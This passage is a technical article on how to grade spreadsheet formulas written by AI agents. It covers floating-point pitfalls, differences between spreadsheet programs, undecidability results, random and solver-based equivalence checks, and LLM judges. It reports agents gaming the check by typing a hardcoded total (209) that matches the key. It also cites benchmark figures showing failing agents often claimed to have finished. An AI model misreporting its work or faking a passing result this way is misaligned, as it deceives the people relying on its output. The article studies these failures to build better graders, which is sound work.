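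IFERROR replaces any error with the chosen value. The last pair in the table agrees when an order line has no units, which is probably the case the agent had in mind. But if the price is missing, the IFERROR formula returns 0 and nobody sees that anything is wrong. Likewise, `IFERROR(VLOOKUP(...),0)` returns 0 both when the code isn't in the list and when the price it finds is itself an error. The older form that Microsoft lists, which tests for #N/A with ISNA, would show any other error.

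### Floating-point arithmetic

Some formulas differ even on ordinary numbers. Excel stores numbers in binary floating point, a format with a fixed number of binary digits, and keeps about 15 decimal digits. Binary can't represent 0.1 or 0.01 exactly, just as decimal can't represent 1/3, so Excel stores the nearest number it can. These small errors carry through a calculation, which may round again at each step.

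Mathematically, 35/100 and 35\*0.01 are both 0.35. The division starts from two exact whole numbers and rounds once. The multiplication starts from the stored 0.01, which is slightly too large, and ends at the next number up:

```
35/100     0.34999999999999998
35*0.01    0.35000000000000003
```

`35/100` and `35*0.01` differ by about 5.6E-17 (5.6 divided by 10 to the power 17), but Excel normally hides the difference. According to Microsoft's *Floating-point arithmetic may give inaccurate results in Excel*, versions since Excel 97 correct an addition or subtraction whose result is at or very close to zero, so `=35/100-35*0.01` returns 0.

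In practice, Excel makes this correction only if the subtraction is the last step of the formula, and an outer pair of parentheses counts as another step. For example, `=(35/100-35*0.01)` returns about -5.6E-17. Microsoft documents the correction but not the effect of parentheses, so a developer should check that effect in the grader's version of Excel. Formulas with the same tree normally give the same result, but this one gives a different result without its outer parentheses.

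A similar problem arises when a grader cancels equal terms, reducing `=A1+B1-A1` to `=B1`. In Microsoft's example, A1 is 1.2E+200 and B1 is 1E+100. Excel stores their sum as 1.2E+200 because B1 is too small to change any of the digits it keeps. The original formula therefore returns 0, while the simplified one returns 1E+100. The rewrite is safe only if the numbers are close enough in size for 15 digits to cover both.

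### What a tolerance repairs

A grader can accept results that differ by less than a set tolerance. This removes most rejections caused by rounding, but the tolerance has to suit the size of the numbers. A relative tolerance, such as one part in a billion, works for most totals but fails when the correct result is zero, because one billionth of zero is still zero and no difference is allowed. *Excel tips and tricks 447*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, shows a trial balance that should add up to zero but comes to -0.00000000094769. With an absolute tolerance of half a cent, the grader would accept it.

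A loose tolerance can cause a grader to accept real mistakes. Suppose row 4 of the order sheet has one unit at a price of 1. The correct total with tax is 210.10, but the agent that leaves out row 4 still gets 209, which a tolerance of 1% would accept. The tolerance should be only large enough to cover rounding.

A tolerance on the final result doesn't help if a later step turns a tiny difference into a large one. This can happen with PySheetGrader's ROUNDUP pair, in which one formula rounds up `B2/100` and the other rounds up `B2*0.01`, both to B4 decimal places. If B2 is 35 and B4 is 2, a program that rounded up the exact stored values would return 0.35 for the first and 0.36 for the second. Whether a spreadsheet program does this depends on how it implements ROUNDUP.

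Comparisons can turn such a difference into a different word. Tomsk6653 (2025), in *Excel MOD bug?*, found that `MOD(23.1,2.1)`, the remainder after division, returns 4.44089E-16 in Excel although 23.1 is exactly 11 times 2.1. Take two ways to test whether A1 is a multiple of B1:

```
=IF(MOD(A1,B1)=0,"whole","part")
=IF(A1/B1=INT(A1/B1),"whole","part")
```

With 23.1 and 2.1, the first formula returns "part" because the remainder isn't zero, while the second returns "whole" because the stored quotient is exactly 11. The formulas agree for positive whole numbers of moderate size, so converting amounts to cents first would avoid the problem. Rounding the remainder before testing it also works.

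Excel compares numbers more strictly in some operations than in others. Excel Off The Grid's *Excel can calculate the wrong results* shows that a test with `=` treats 20.4 and 20.3+0.1 as equal, while VLOOKUP treats them as different. An agent that replaces an equality test with an exact lookup can therefore get a different answer from the same two cells.

### Excel, LibreOffice and recalculation libraries

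Graders often recalculate workbooks without Excel, because LibreOffice and code libraries are easier to run on a server. These programs give the same results as Excel for most formulas, but the exceptions also tend to involve text, errors and rounding.

*Open Document Format for Office Applications (OpenDocument) Version 1.2* (OASIS, 2011), the standard for LibreOffice's file format, leaves several choices to the program or the document's settings. One is whether text comparisons are case-sensitive. If A1 contains "paid", `=IF(A1="Paid",1,0)` returns 1 in Excel but 0 in a program set to be case-sensitive. Another is whether search patterns are read as wildcards or regular expressions. As a wildcard pattern, "A\*" matches any text that begins with A. As a regular expression, it matches any number of A's in a row, so it doesn't match the whole of "Apple".

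Both the standard and Excel also allow a setting that calculates with numbers as displayed instead of as stored. If the answer key has this setting on and the agent's workbook has it off, identical formulas can give different totals.

Error codes are a poor basis for comparison between programs. In LibreOffice's *Bug 146377*, a user reports that `=AND(NA();1)` returns #N/A but `=AND(NA();IFERROR(NA();1))` returns Err:504, although the second argument evaluates to 1 in both. A grader that requires the same error code would mark these formulas as different. Checking whether both results are errors is usually enough.

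Libraries can also differ from Excel in the last digits. A library with plain floating-point arithmetic would return about -5.6E-17 for `=35/100-35*0.01`, where Excel returns 0. According to GRID's *Excel floating point arithmetic*, the developers of the company's recalculation engine, Apiary, copied Excel's way of comparing rounded numbers and its other main correction. Microsoft notes that Excel's own results on Windows RT computers, which have a different kind of processor, may differ from those on ordinary PCs at the 14th or 15th digit.

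The simplest precaution is to recalculate the answer key and the agent's workbook in the same program with the same settings. If the grader compares a value that Excel saved in the key with one that a library calculated for the agent, it may mark the agent wrong for a difference between the programs. Because this precaution doesn't show how the agent's workbook behaves in other programs, the grader should use the program that the workbook's users have.

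### After someone inserts a column

Lookups that agree on every input can behave differently after an edit, as SUM and a chain of additions do. With the price list in G2:H4, these formulas both find an exact match and return the price:

```
=VLOOKUP(F2,G2:H4,2,FALSE)
=INDEX(H2:H4,MATCH(F2,G2:G4,0))
```

If F2 is 20, both return 4. Now suppose someone inserts a column for supplier names between the codes and the prices. Excel adjusts the references, so the prices are in column I and the formulas become:

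```
=VLOOKUP(F2,G2:I4,2,FALSE)
=INDEX(I2:I4,MATCH(F2,G2:G4,0))
```

The number 2 in VLOOKUP is a constant, so Excel does not adjust it. The first formula now returns the supplier's name, or 0 while the new column is empty, and the second still returns 4.

An INDEX formula with a fixed column number, such as `=INDEX(G2:H4,MATCH(F2,G2:G4,0),2)`, fails the same way. VLOOKUP can also keep working after the insertion if the agent replaces the 2 with `COLUMNS(G2:H2)`, which counts the columns and rises to 3.

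A grader should record this separately from correctness, as with a missing dollar sign, and should fail the VLOOKUP formula only if the task asked for a workbook that other people can extend.

### Stating the allowed inputs

Frost, Kenyo and Matta (2018) say in *Automated Grading, Analysis, and Feedback in Excel Assignments* that a valid formula should turn any set of given inputs into the correct outputs. To apply this definition, the grader's author has to decide which inputs count. The nested IF and the version with AND are equivalent if B2 is the number of employees in an active department, but not if B2 is last year's sales of a new product.

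The first section's rule for the order sheet excludes text, which is enough to accept a chain of additions in place of SUM. It also rules out `=D4/B4` as a way to get the price, because units may be zero. But it doesn't mention blank cells, so it can't decide whether an agent may calculate the average price with SUM and ROWS. Nor does it cover filters or rounding. A fuller version might read:

- Units are whole numbers from 0 to 10,000.
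- Prices are from 0 to 10,000, with at most two decimal places.
- The tax rate is from 0 to 1.
- No input cell is blank or contains text or an error.
- No filter is active.
- Excel recalculates both workbooks with its default settings.
- Totals may differ by up to half a cent.

These limits also have to match the data the grader uses. Frost and colleagues' 2021 grader varies the numbers by up to 5% for each student, mainly to deter copying. Changes of this size never turn a nonzero number into zero or a number into text, so they wouldn't distinguish the nested IF from the version with AND.

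The answer key isn't a reliable standard for inputs outside the allowed set. If a price is "n/a", for example, the key returns an error, which shows the user that something is missing, but the number from the SUMPRODUCT formula may be more useful as a provisional total. The key's author probably didn't choose between these behaviours on purpose, so an agent shouldn't lose marks for differing from the key on such inputs. If the task mentions missing prices, they belong among the allowed inputs, and the author should first check that the key handles them as intended.

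## What can be proved about formula equivalence, and what cannot

Even when the grader's author has stated the allowed inputs, which gives "equivalent" an exact meaning, no program can decide equivalence for every pair of formulas. This follows from a theorem about equations in whole numbers. But programs can decide equivalence for several large classes of formulas, including all those in the order sheet. The arguments below assume exact arithmetic and cells that contain numbers, or TRUE and FALSE. They exclude blanks, errors and rounding, which make some otherwise equivalent formulas give different results in practice.

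### Two formulas and an equation

A polynomial is an expression built from cells and whole numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as `A1^2-61*B1^2-1`. Take any polynomial p and compare these two formulas:

```
=IF(p=0,1,0)
=0
```

The two formulas give different results only for inputs that make p zero. If the cells can hold whole numbers of any size, the formulas are equivalent exactly when p = 0 has no whole-number solution.

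In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert posed, as the tenth in a list of problems, the task of finding a method that would tell, for any such equation, whether it has a solution. *Hilbert's Tenth Problem is Unsolvable* (Davis, 1973) gives a full proof that no such method exists and credits the result to Yuri Matiyasevich, who announced it in January 1970. A grader that could decide equivalence for all formulas would provide such a method, so no such grader can exist.

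In the example above, the smallest solution of A1² − 61×B1² = 1 in positive whole numbers is A1 = 1,766,319,049 and B1 = 226,153,980, so a grader that tried every such pair up to a hundred million would find no difference between the two formulas. The theorem rules out a single method that works for equations of every type, but mathematicians have a method for this type.

The proof turns computer programs into equations. In the 1930s, Alan Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a method existed, someone could write a program H that reads another program's number and stops exactly when that program, given its own number, runs forever. Given its own number, H would stop exactly when it didn't stop, which is a contradiction. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, explains the link to equations. There is a polynomial with a special variable,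 t, that can be set to any program's number. If p is the resulting polynomial, the equation p=0 has a solution exactly when the program stops. The formula `=IF(p=0,1,0)` always returns 0 exactly when p=0 has no solution, so deciding whether it is equivalent to `=0` would decide whether the program stops.

A grader can still, in principle, confirm any real difference between these two formulas, because a program that tries all combinations in order will reach a solution to p = 0 if one exists. If there is no solution, the search never ends. The theorem also doesn't make any single pair of formulas undecidable. As Poonen points out, any single yes-or-no question has an algorithm that answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which one.

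### Sine, rounding and LAMBDA

Polynomials are easier to compare when the cells may hold any real number, not only whole numbers. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical words such as "and" and "for all". IF, MIN, MAX and ABS can be written in these terms, so the procedure can decide whether two formulas are equivalent if they use only these functions and ordinary arithmetic. It can become impractically slow as the number of cells grows.

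Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable again, as Daniel Richardson showed in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968). sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas with sine can encode Hilbert's problem even when their variables are real numbers. Poonen applies the result to automatic homework graders. For an expression f, `=f` and `=ABS(f)` are equivalent exactly when f is never negative. No algorithm can decide this for every f built from whole numbers, one input cell, addition, multiplication and sine.

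Sine is rare in invoices, but rounding functions cause the same problem. The test `A1=INT(A1)` is true only for whole numbers, so a formula can require a whole number in each cell before it checks whether p is zero. A grader therefore can't avoid the problem by letting the cells hold decimals.

LAMBDA leads to undecidability more directly. This function, which Microsoft Research announced in December 2020, lets users define new functions in Excel's formula language, and those functions can call themselves. This made the language Turing-complete, meaning that a formula can in principle carry out any computation. (Someone had already built a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, from ordinary Excel formulas. But it used one row per step, so the sheet's length limited how long it could run.)

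Suppose an agent defines a function called REACHONE:

```
=LAMBDA(n, IF(n=1, 0,
    IF(ISEVEN(n), REACHONE(n/2), REACHONE(3*n+1))))
```

The recursive LAMBDA function `REACHONE` halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds 1. It repeats this until it reaches 1, then returns 0. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. `=REACHONE(A1)` is equivalent to `=0` for positive whole numbers if every starting number eventually reaches 1. Whether every number does is the Collatz problem, which Poonen describes as open since the 1930s. In generalized versions of the problem, the rule for the next number depends on the remainder after division by some number m. Researchers have proved that no algorithm decides all problems of this form, and each one can be written as a short LAMBDA formula. Excel stops a recursion that goes too deep and returns an error,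 so this argument applies to the formula language, not to any installed copy of Excel.

### Checking every input

Excel stores a number in 64 bits, so a cell can hold at most 2^64 different numbers. If two formulas have no recursion, a program could compare them on every combination of input values and would eventually finish. In this strict sense, the undecidability theorems don't apply to actual workbooks.

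Checking every combination of inputs is rarely practical, because two cells already have 2^128 combinations. At a billion combinations a second, the check would take about 10^22 years. A narrow domain can make the check practical for a small formula. Under the fuller rule for the order sheet, the units and price of a single line have about ten billion combinations, so checking a formula for D2 at the same speed would take about ten seconds. The total in D6 depends on four lines and has about 10^40 combinations, which is too many to check this way.

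### Polynomials

After substitution, the key's D7 is a polynomial: (B2×C2 + B3×C3 + B4×C4 + B5×C5) × (1 + E1). Two polynomials give the same result for all numbers exactly when they have the same terms after someone multiplies out the parentheses and collects like terms. Here a mismatch in canonical form proves that the formulas differ, whereas for formulas in general it leaves the question open. (The cells must be able to take enough values. If A1 can only be 0 or 1, then A1² and A1 always agree.)

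To avoid multiplying out, a grader can evaluate both formulas on random inputs. Let q be the difference between the two formulas, and let d be its degree, the largest number of cells multiplied together in one term, counting repeats. The grader picks each cell's value independently and at random from a set S with |S| members. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma states that if q isn't zero for all inputs, then

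probability that q = 0 on the random input ≤ d / |S|

With one input cell, the difference between two inequivalent formulas is a nonzero polynomial of degree d. It has at most d roots, so the formulas can agree on at most d of the |S| values. The general case follows by induction on the number of input cells.

For the agent that left out row 4, q is B4×C4×(1+E1), which has degree 3. If the grader picks each input at random from 1,000 values, the chance of missing the error is at most 3/1,000. If those values are the whole numbers from 0 to 999, the actual chance is about 2/1,000, because the grader misses the error only when B4 or C4 is zero. Two independent trials reduce the bound to 9 in a million. A single difference proves that the formulas aren't equivalent, but agreement only makes equivalence very likely.

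The bound applies only to polynomials in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover formulas with conditions. `=IF(A1=417,1,0)` differs from `=0` only when A1 is 417, so a test with one random whole number from 0 to 999 would miss the difference 99.9% of the time.

### TRUE and FALSE

If every input cell contains TRUE or FALSE, a program can always decide equivalence by trying every combination. Suppose A1 shows whether a customer has paid and B1 whether the order is on hold. `=AND(A1,NOT(B1))` and `=NOT(OR(NOT(A1),B1))` agree on all four combinations, so they are equivalent. But each extra cell doubles the number of combinations, so twenty cells have about a million and sixty have about 10^18.

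No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is coNP-complete. It is in the class coNP because one combination on which the formulas differ proves that they are not equivalent, and anyone can check that combination quickly. "Complete" means that it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Comparing a condition F with `=FALSE` shows why. The two are equivalent exactly when no combination makes F true, so a fast equivalence checker could also be used to determine quickly whether any given condition can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, and a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, including many in scheduling and routing.

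This describes the worst case. Most conditions in workbooks refer to only a few cells, and a grader can check those immediately.

### Linear formulas with IF

Many spreadsheet formulas combine conditions with linear arithmetic, which adds and subtracts cells and multiplies them by constants. For example, suppose a company gives ten units free and charges for the rest. The key has `=IF(A1>10,A1-10,0)` and the agent has `=MAX(0,A1-10)`. The proof that they are equivalent for all numbers has two cases:

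- If A1 is greater than 10, the IF formula returns A1 − 10. This is positive, so MAX returns it too.
- If A1 is 10 or less, the IF formula returns 0. A1 − 10 is then zero or negative, so MAX also returns 0.

Every number falls into one of the two cases, so nothing is left to test.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can find such proofs automatically. The grader has it search for an input on which the formulas differ. If the solver shows that there is none, the formulas are equivalent, and if it finds one, the grader has a counterexample. Compiler developers use the same method to check replacements such as the faster form of multiplying by 2, the example in *PrediPrune* (2025).

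To encode the example, write x for A1, f for the key's result and g for the agent's. The solver then has to satisfy three conditions together:

```
(x > 10 and f = x-10)    or  (x <= 10 and f = 0)
(x-10 > 0 and g = x-10)  or  (x-10 <= 0 and g = 0)
f and g are different
```

A typical solver has two parts, as *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) explains. One handles the logic and chooses an option from each "or", and the other uses arithmetic to check whether any number satisfies those options.

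| Chosen for the key | Chosen for the agent | Why no input works |
|---|---|---|
| x > 10 | x − 10 > 0 | f and g are both x − 10 |
| x > 10 | x − 10 ≤ 0 | x can't be both above 10 and at most 10 |
| x ≤ 10 | x − 10 > 0 | x can't be both above 10 and at most 10 |
| x ≤ 10 | x − 10 ≤ 0 | f and g are both 0 |

All four combinations fail, so the formulas are equivalent. If the agent had written `=MAX(0,A1-9)`, the solver might have returned A1 = 10, where the key gives 0 and the agent's formula gives 1.

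The allowed inputs become further conditions. For instance, if B2 must be at least 0, a solver can prove that `=MAX(0,B2)` equals `=B2`. The author also has to choose what kind of numbers the solver uses. In an example from Wellesley College's course notes, x + 1 < x has no solution in ordinary whole numbers, but x = 7 is a solution in 4-bit arithmetic, because 7 is the largest number and adding 1 wraps around to a negative one. Similarly, a proof about exact numbers doesn't cover Excel's rounding.

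Small problems take little time. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) reports that the solver Z3 finished every comparison of logical formulas in under a second. But the number of combinations can grow quickly, depending on how the conditions are arranged. A chain of ten nested IFs, such as a table of tax bands, has only 11 outcomes, so two such formulas have 121 pairs of outcomes. A sum over 40 rows with a separate IF in each row has 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion. Once a solver finds that two choices conflict, it never tries them together again, so it skips many of these combinations. The grader can also compare the rows one at a time, which replaces the trillion combinations with 40 proofs like the one above.

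Long ranges make equivalence harder to prove for functions that select or sort values, but have little effect for plain sums. `=SUMIF(B2:B1001,">10",C2:C1001)` becomes 1,000 conditions, one for each row. A median depends on how its inputs rank by size, and ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

A formula that multiplies two input cells, such as `=B2*C2`, falls outside linear arithmetic. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (2024), which uses solvers to compare optimization models, warns that nonlinear or very complex models may be too hard for the solvers. The grader can first multiply everything out and then give each product its own symbol, so that B2×C2 becomes a single unknown. If the solver proves the rewritten formulas equal, the originals are equal too. If it finds a difference, the grader has to check it, because the solver may have chosen a value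 for the product that doesn't match its values for B2 and C2.

### Tools for spreadsheets

No published tool seems to prove the equivalence of spreadsheet formulas at scale. The closest work uses solvers for debugging. The program in a master's thesis described in Hoefler (2015) takes a spreadsheet and a failing test case, meaning inputs for which someone knows the right result and the spreadsheet gives a different one. It converts both into conditions and, for each cell, adds a variable that records whether the formula is sound. The solver looks for contradictions and returns the cells that may be faulty. This could help a grader explain a wrong total, but it needs a failing test. The project that rewrote nested IF formulas automatically didn't use a prover either.

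A prover needs an exact definition of each function, which is hard to get for Excel. According to Microsoft Research, the only precise documentation of what Excel formulas mean is Excel's source code. Its researchers wrote their own definition and a program, Calc.ts, that follows it. This took many experiments, and they sometimes had to ask Excel's engineers to check the source code, though they had expected the language to be simple. For example, INDEX returns a reference to a cell rather than the cell's value, so `=ROW(INDEX(A7:A99,3))` returns 9, the cell's row number. A prover that treated INDEX as returning a number would get this formula wrong.

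### Results from database queries

Provers for database queries give the best idea of what might be possible. SQL queries filter, combine and add up tables much as SUMIF and lookup formulas do, and query equivalence is also undecidable in general. Some provers can certify that two queries agree on tables of any size, but when they find no proof, the queries may still be equivalent. Others limit the number of rows, represent each row symbolically, and use an SMT solver to search for tables on which the queries give different results.

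*Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested SQLution, a search-based prover, on a task that closely resembles grading. Each test case paired a query written by a language model with the reference answer to the same question. Removing ambiguous cases left 997 pairs, of which 271 were not equivalent. The table shows how many of those 271 pairs each of three provers could show to be non-equivalent.

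| Most rows per table | SQLution | Polygon | VeriEQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 105 | 70 |
| 2 | 257 | 138 | 79 |
| 3 | 265 | 140 | 81 |
| 4 | 269 | 140 | 81 |

SQLution separated the last two pairs with a limit of ten rows. Its median time was 8 milliseconds on the pairs used to compare its speed with Polygon's. Most of its lead came from supporting more of SQL, but it still failed on 17 of 127 pairs in another test because they used unsupported features. A spreadsheet prover would probably face the same problem with Excel's functions.

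Given these small limits, a grader might be able to compare two SUMIF formulas over 10,000 rows by testing them on three or four rows, but only if both formulas treat all rows alike. If an agent's range stops one row early, the formulas differ only in how they treat that last row, and shortening the ranges for the test may hide the error.

Ding and colleagues note that provers of this type return "equivalent" by default if they run out of time. A grader that trusted this result would wrongly accept formulas that were too hard to check, so it should record timeouts as undecided.

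*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used a prover to regrade ten systems that translate questions into SQL. The standard test is a value match, which runs each query on one database and compares its output with the reference query's. The prover instead searched for a database on which the two queries gave different outputs. Under this test, the systems' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the first-place system dropped to third. The prover, an extension of *VeriEQL* (2024), could handle 94% to 97% of the queries that had passed the standard test, and it found a difference in less than four seconds on average. On a harder set of questions, it could handle only 51% to 61%.

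They also ran both queries on each database the prover found, and 93% to 96% of the differences were real. A spreadsheet grader can do the same by putting the prover's input into both workbooks and recalculating them. This keeps the agent from being marked wrong because of a mistake in the prover's model of Excel.

A real difference still doesn't show which side is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 differences for one system and blamed the system's query in only 26% of them. The reference query was wrong more often. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the standard test but disagreed with the reference query on some other database. The reference query had a problem in 31 of these, and the systems were clearly at fault in only two. If a solver finds an input that separates an agent's formula from the key's, someone should work out the correct result for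 that input before the agent loses marks, especially if other agents disagree with the key in the same way.

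## Testing undecided pairs on inputs, or giving them to a judge

When rewriting and proof leave a pair of formulas undecided, the grader can run both on chosen inputs and compare the results, or ask a language model to read them. A test can prove that two formulas differ, but matching results rarely prove that they are equivalent. A model may find mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but its judgments are sometimes wrong.

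### Cheap checks first

Macquarie University's marking script runs its checks in this order:

1. Does the student's cell contain a formula?
2. Does the formula's text match the answer, ignoring spaces and dollar signs, or an alternative answer or common mistake that the teacher has listed? A listed mistake gets no marks, and the student sees the teacher's feedback on it.
3. If nothing matches, does the formula use the same input cells as the answer?
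4. If it does, do both formulas give the same result when the script puts random values in those cells?

If the student's formula is wrong, the script tries to give more precise feedback, for example by checking whether the formula shares a stretch of text with the answer.

In the order sheet, the typed 209 fails the check that the cell contains a formula. An agent that enters `=209` passes that check but fails the next, because its formula doesn't read any input cells. If the key for D6 is `=SUM(D2:D5)`, the answer `=D5+D3+D2+D4` reads the same four cells and passes on random inputs, even if no teacher has listed it as an accepted answer.

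According to the documentation, the script accepts correct alternatives whether or not the teacher lists them, so listing one only changes the feedback. In fact, a valid formula that reads different cells, such as `=AVERAGE(D2:D5)*ROWS(A2:A5)`, can pass only if the teacher has listed it.

The same-inputs check adds little accuracy. It catches a missing row without relying on chance, but random inputs would nearly always catch it too, and the check marks down every valid formula that reads different cells.

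A grader doesn't need the check if it varies every cell that either formula reads. Suppose an agent writes `=D6*(1+E1)+H1` in D7, and H1 is empty. If the grader changes only the key's nine inputs, this formula always gives the same result as the key. If it also puts a number in H1, the results differ. The formula with ROWS passes the same test, because the contents of column A don't affect it. Whether the grader should deduct marks for the reference to H1 depends on whether the task allows anyone to type a number there.

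The grader also has to decide where to put the test values. If it overwrites D6 with a random number, it tests only the formula in D7, so the agent that left out row 4 passes. Changing the units and prices and recalculating the workbook tests the whole calculation and exposes the missing row.

### Choosing inputs for a pair of formulas

Random values work well for formulas that only add, subtract and multiply, as the Schwartz–Zippel lemma shows, but badly for formulas with conditions. Suppose the key marks large orders with `=IF(B2>=100,"bulk","single")` and the agent writes `=IF(B2>100,"bulk","single")`. On whole numbers from 0 to 999, the formulas differ only at 100.

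If two formulas differ on a share p of the inputs, the chance that n independent random draws reveal it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1/1,000 and n = 20, the chance of finding the difference is about 2%. The grader would need about 3,000 draws to raise it to 95%. Testing 99, 100 and 101 finds the difference every time. Twenty matching draws are weak evidence in general, because a pair that differs on 14% of the inputs has about a one in twenty chance of matching on all of them.

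The grader can read these values from the formulas. For each constant that a formula compares with a cell, the grader tests the constant and the nearest allowed value on either side. If the cell holds a price with two decimal places and the constant is 100, the grader tests 99.99, 100 and 100.01.

The grader needs to choose test inputs using the constants from both formulas. An agent might add a second discount level, writing `=IF(B2>=500,0.8,IF(B2>=100,0.9,1))` where the key has `=IF(B2>=100,0.9,1)`. The two formulas agree at 99, 100 and 101, the inputs around the key's threshold. They differ at 500, which the grader would test only because it appears in the agent's formula.

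Some boundaries don't appear as constants in an input cell's range. If the condition compares two cells, as in `B2>C2`, the grader should include a case where they are equal. If the condition tests a calculated cell, the grader has to find inputs that produce the boundary value. For example, if `=IF(D6>=100,0,15)` gives free delivery on orders of 100 or more, the grader can test 99, 100 and 101 units on one line at a price of 1, with all the other lines set to zero units. A solver can find such inputs when the arithmetic is harder.

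Tests of text conditions and lookups need values that occur in the spreadsheet. Random text will almost never equal "Premium", so two formulas that select premium products would both find nothing and agree, even if they differ on real data. If a price list contains the codes 10, 20 and 30, a random code from 0 to 999 is on the list only 0.3% of the time. The grader should test each code on the list, as well as a missing code between two of them, such as 25, to distinguish an exact lookup from an approximate one.

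For ordinary arithmetic, the most informative test gives every input a different nonzero value. The second test in the table below uses units of 2, 3, 5 and 7, prices of 11, 13, 17 and 19, and a tax rate of 0.2. The last two tests each change one part of the second test.

| Inputs | Key | Typed 209 | Row 4 left out | `=D6*(1-E1)` | `=D6*1.1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present data | 209 | 209 | 209 | 171 | 209 |
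| all different, none zero | 334.8 | 209 | 232.8 | 223.2 | 306.9 |
| the same with a tax rate of 0 | 279 | 209 | 194 | 279 | 306.9 |
| the same with all units 0 | 0 | 209 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second test catches all four mistakes. Setting all the units to zero catches only the typed number, because multiplying by zero hides the other three. Zeros are still needed for formulas that divide or test for zero, but the grader should usually set one cell to zero at a time.

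The grader should also change most other inputs one at a time. Trying every combination of three values for each of nine cells takes 19,683 runs, while starting from one base case and trying two other values for each cell takes 19. Changing one cell at a time misses differences that appear only when two cells change together, such as a discount for at least 100 units at a price above 50. The grader can try all combinations for the few cells that appear in the same condition.

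Blanks and text belong in the tests only if the task allows them, and the fuller rule for the order sheet doesn't allow them. The ends of the allowed ranges, such as 10,000 units or a tax rate of 1, are always fair tests.

PySheetGrader instead relies on test cases the teacher writes by hand, and uses them for the ROUNDUP pair that its algebra can't match. Good tests for that pair would include an amount that divides evenly by 100, one that doesn't, and 35 rounded to two decimal places, where floating-point error might make the formulas give different results. If the teacher works out the expected results without using the key's formula, the tests can also expose a mistake in the key. But writing tests takes time, and people tend to test the cases they already had in mind. A few hand-written cases work well alongside values taken from the formulas.

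### Benchmarks that compare computed results

WTM-BENCH, the benchmark in *Back to the Future*, removes formulas, charts and other derived items from real workbooks, and agents must put them back. A program does all the grading, without a language model. It checks only what has changed since the start of the task, and compares the formulas' computed results.

Wrong values were the least common kind of failure in 1,858 failed runs where agents used Python and were given the shortest instructions.

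| Failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| result missing or the wrong shape | 1,157 | 62.3% |
| result in the wrong place | 486 | 26.2% |
| wrong values | 215 | 11.6% |

These runs include charts, pivot tables and conditional formatting as well as formulas, but they still suggest that a grader should locate the agent's result before checking equivalence.

Some of the 486 misplaced results may have been valid work. One of the shortest instructions is "Create a scatter chart in Sheet1 using Age and BMI data", which doesn't specify a cell for the BMI column that the agent also has to create. The longest version puts the BMI figures in D2 to D7. An agent given the short version could have used column E and still followed its instruction.

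The agents' own reports would not have helped settle such cases, because agents that scored close to zero often claimed to have finished (80.7% of the time for Claude models and 43.2% for GPT models).

Xie (2026), in *Formula SPIN*, uses computed results to train a model that writes formulas. An earlier training method penalized every formula that differed from the reference. This meant that `SUM(A1:A5)` could be the right answer in one example and count as a mistake in another, where the reference was `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5`. Xie instead runs each generated formula on the table in the training example and sorts it by the outcome:

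- If it copies the reference exactly or fails to run, training ignores it.
- If it gives a different result from the reference, it gets the full penalty.
- If it gives the same result in another form, it gets at most a quarter of the penalty.

About 15% to 20% of the generated formulas gave the same result as the reference formula but were written differently. When these were treated more leniently, the finished model reproduced the reference formula in 74.9% of test questions, up from 70.6% under the earlier method.

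Xie claims that for spreadsheet formulas "a single table provides complete validation". The order sheet is a counterexample, since the typed 209 and the total without row 4 both match the key on the current data. Coincidental matches are more likely in small tables. In one of Xie's examples, the task is to find the highest fourth-quarter sales among premium products, and the correct answer is `=MAXIFS(F2:F6,G2:G6,"Premium")`. If the table had only one premium product, adding up the premium sales with SUMIFS would give the same number.

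Even pairs that Xie treats as interchangeable can return different results on other data. `=IF(A1>0,A1,0)` and `=MAX(A1,0)` agree for all numbers. But if A1 contains "n/a", the first returns "n/a", because Excel ranks text above numbers, and the second returns 0. Xie also suggests `=SUMIF(B:B,"X",C:C)` as a better version of `=SUMPRODUCT((B:B="X")*(C:C))`. If column C has a text header, only the SUMPRODUCT formula returns #VALUE!, because it tries to multiply the header.

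Relying on one table is more defensible in training than in grading. An accidental match during training only reduces the penalty on one example among tens of thousands, but in a grader it gives a wrong formula full marks.

Xie also uses the grouping when the finished model answers a question. The model writes ten formulas, a program groups them by their results, and the answer is the most probable formula in the largest group. In a test on 128 questions, this raised accuracy from 86.7% to 93.8%. The accuracy score also relies on matching results on one table, so some formulas scored as correct may match only by accident.

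A grader could group many agents' formulas the same way, but using a dozen well-chosen inputs instead of one table. The formulas in each group would agree on all twelve inputs. A reviewer could read only one or two formulas from each group. If a large group disagreed with the answer key, the reviewer would have reason to recheck the key.

### Asking a language model

Yen and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge their financial workbooks. It receives a list of criteria and text versions of the reference workbook and the agent's. If a workbook is too long to fit, the judge gets tools for looking up individual sheets and ranges. It passes or fails each criterion, and for each fail it gives the location, an explanation and a suggested correction. In one case it failed a row of typed dates in D64:AZ65 and recommended calculating them from the financial model's start date.

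The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with 408 expert judgments. Its accuracy, the share of verdicts that agreed with the experts, was 0.92. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged faults that were real with the share of real faults it flagged, was 0.85.

The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and sound items, was 0.88. If the F1 score treats faults as the cases to detect, the three figures fit about 118 faults and 290 sound items, with 25 faults missed and 8 false alarms. By this rough estimate, the judge missed about one fault in five but rarely flagged sound work. Its verdicts also cover things like borders and fonts, so the figures don't measure how well it compares formulas.

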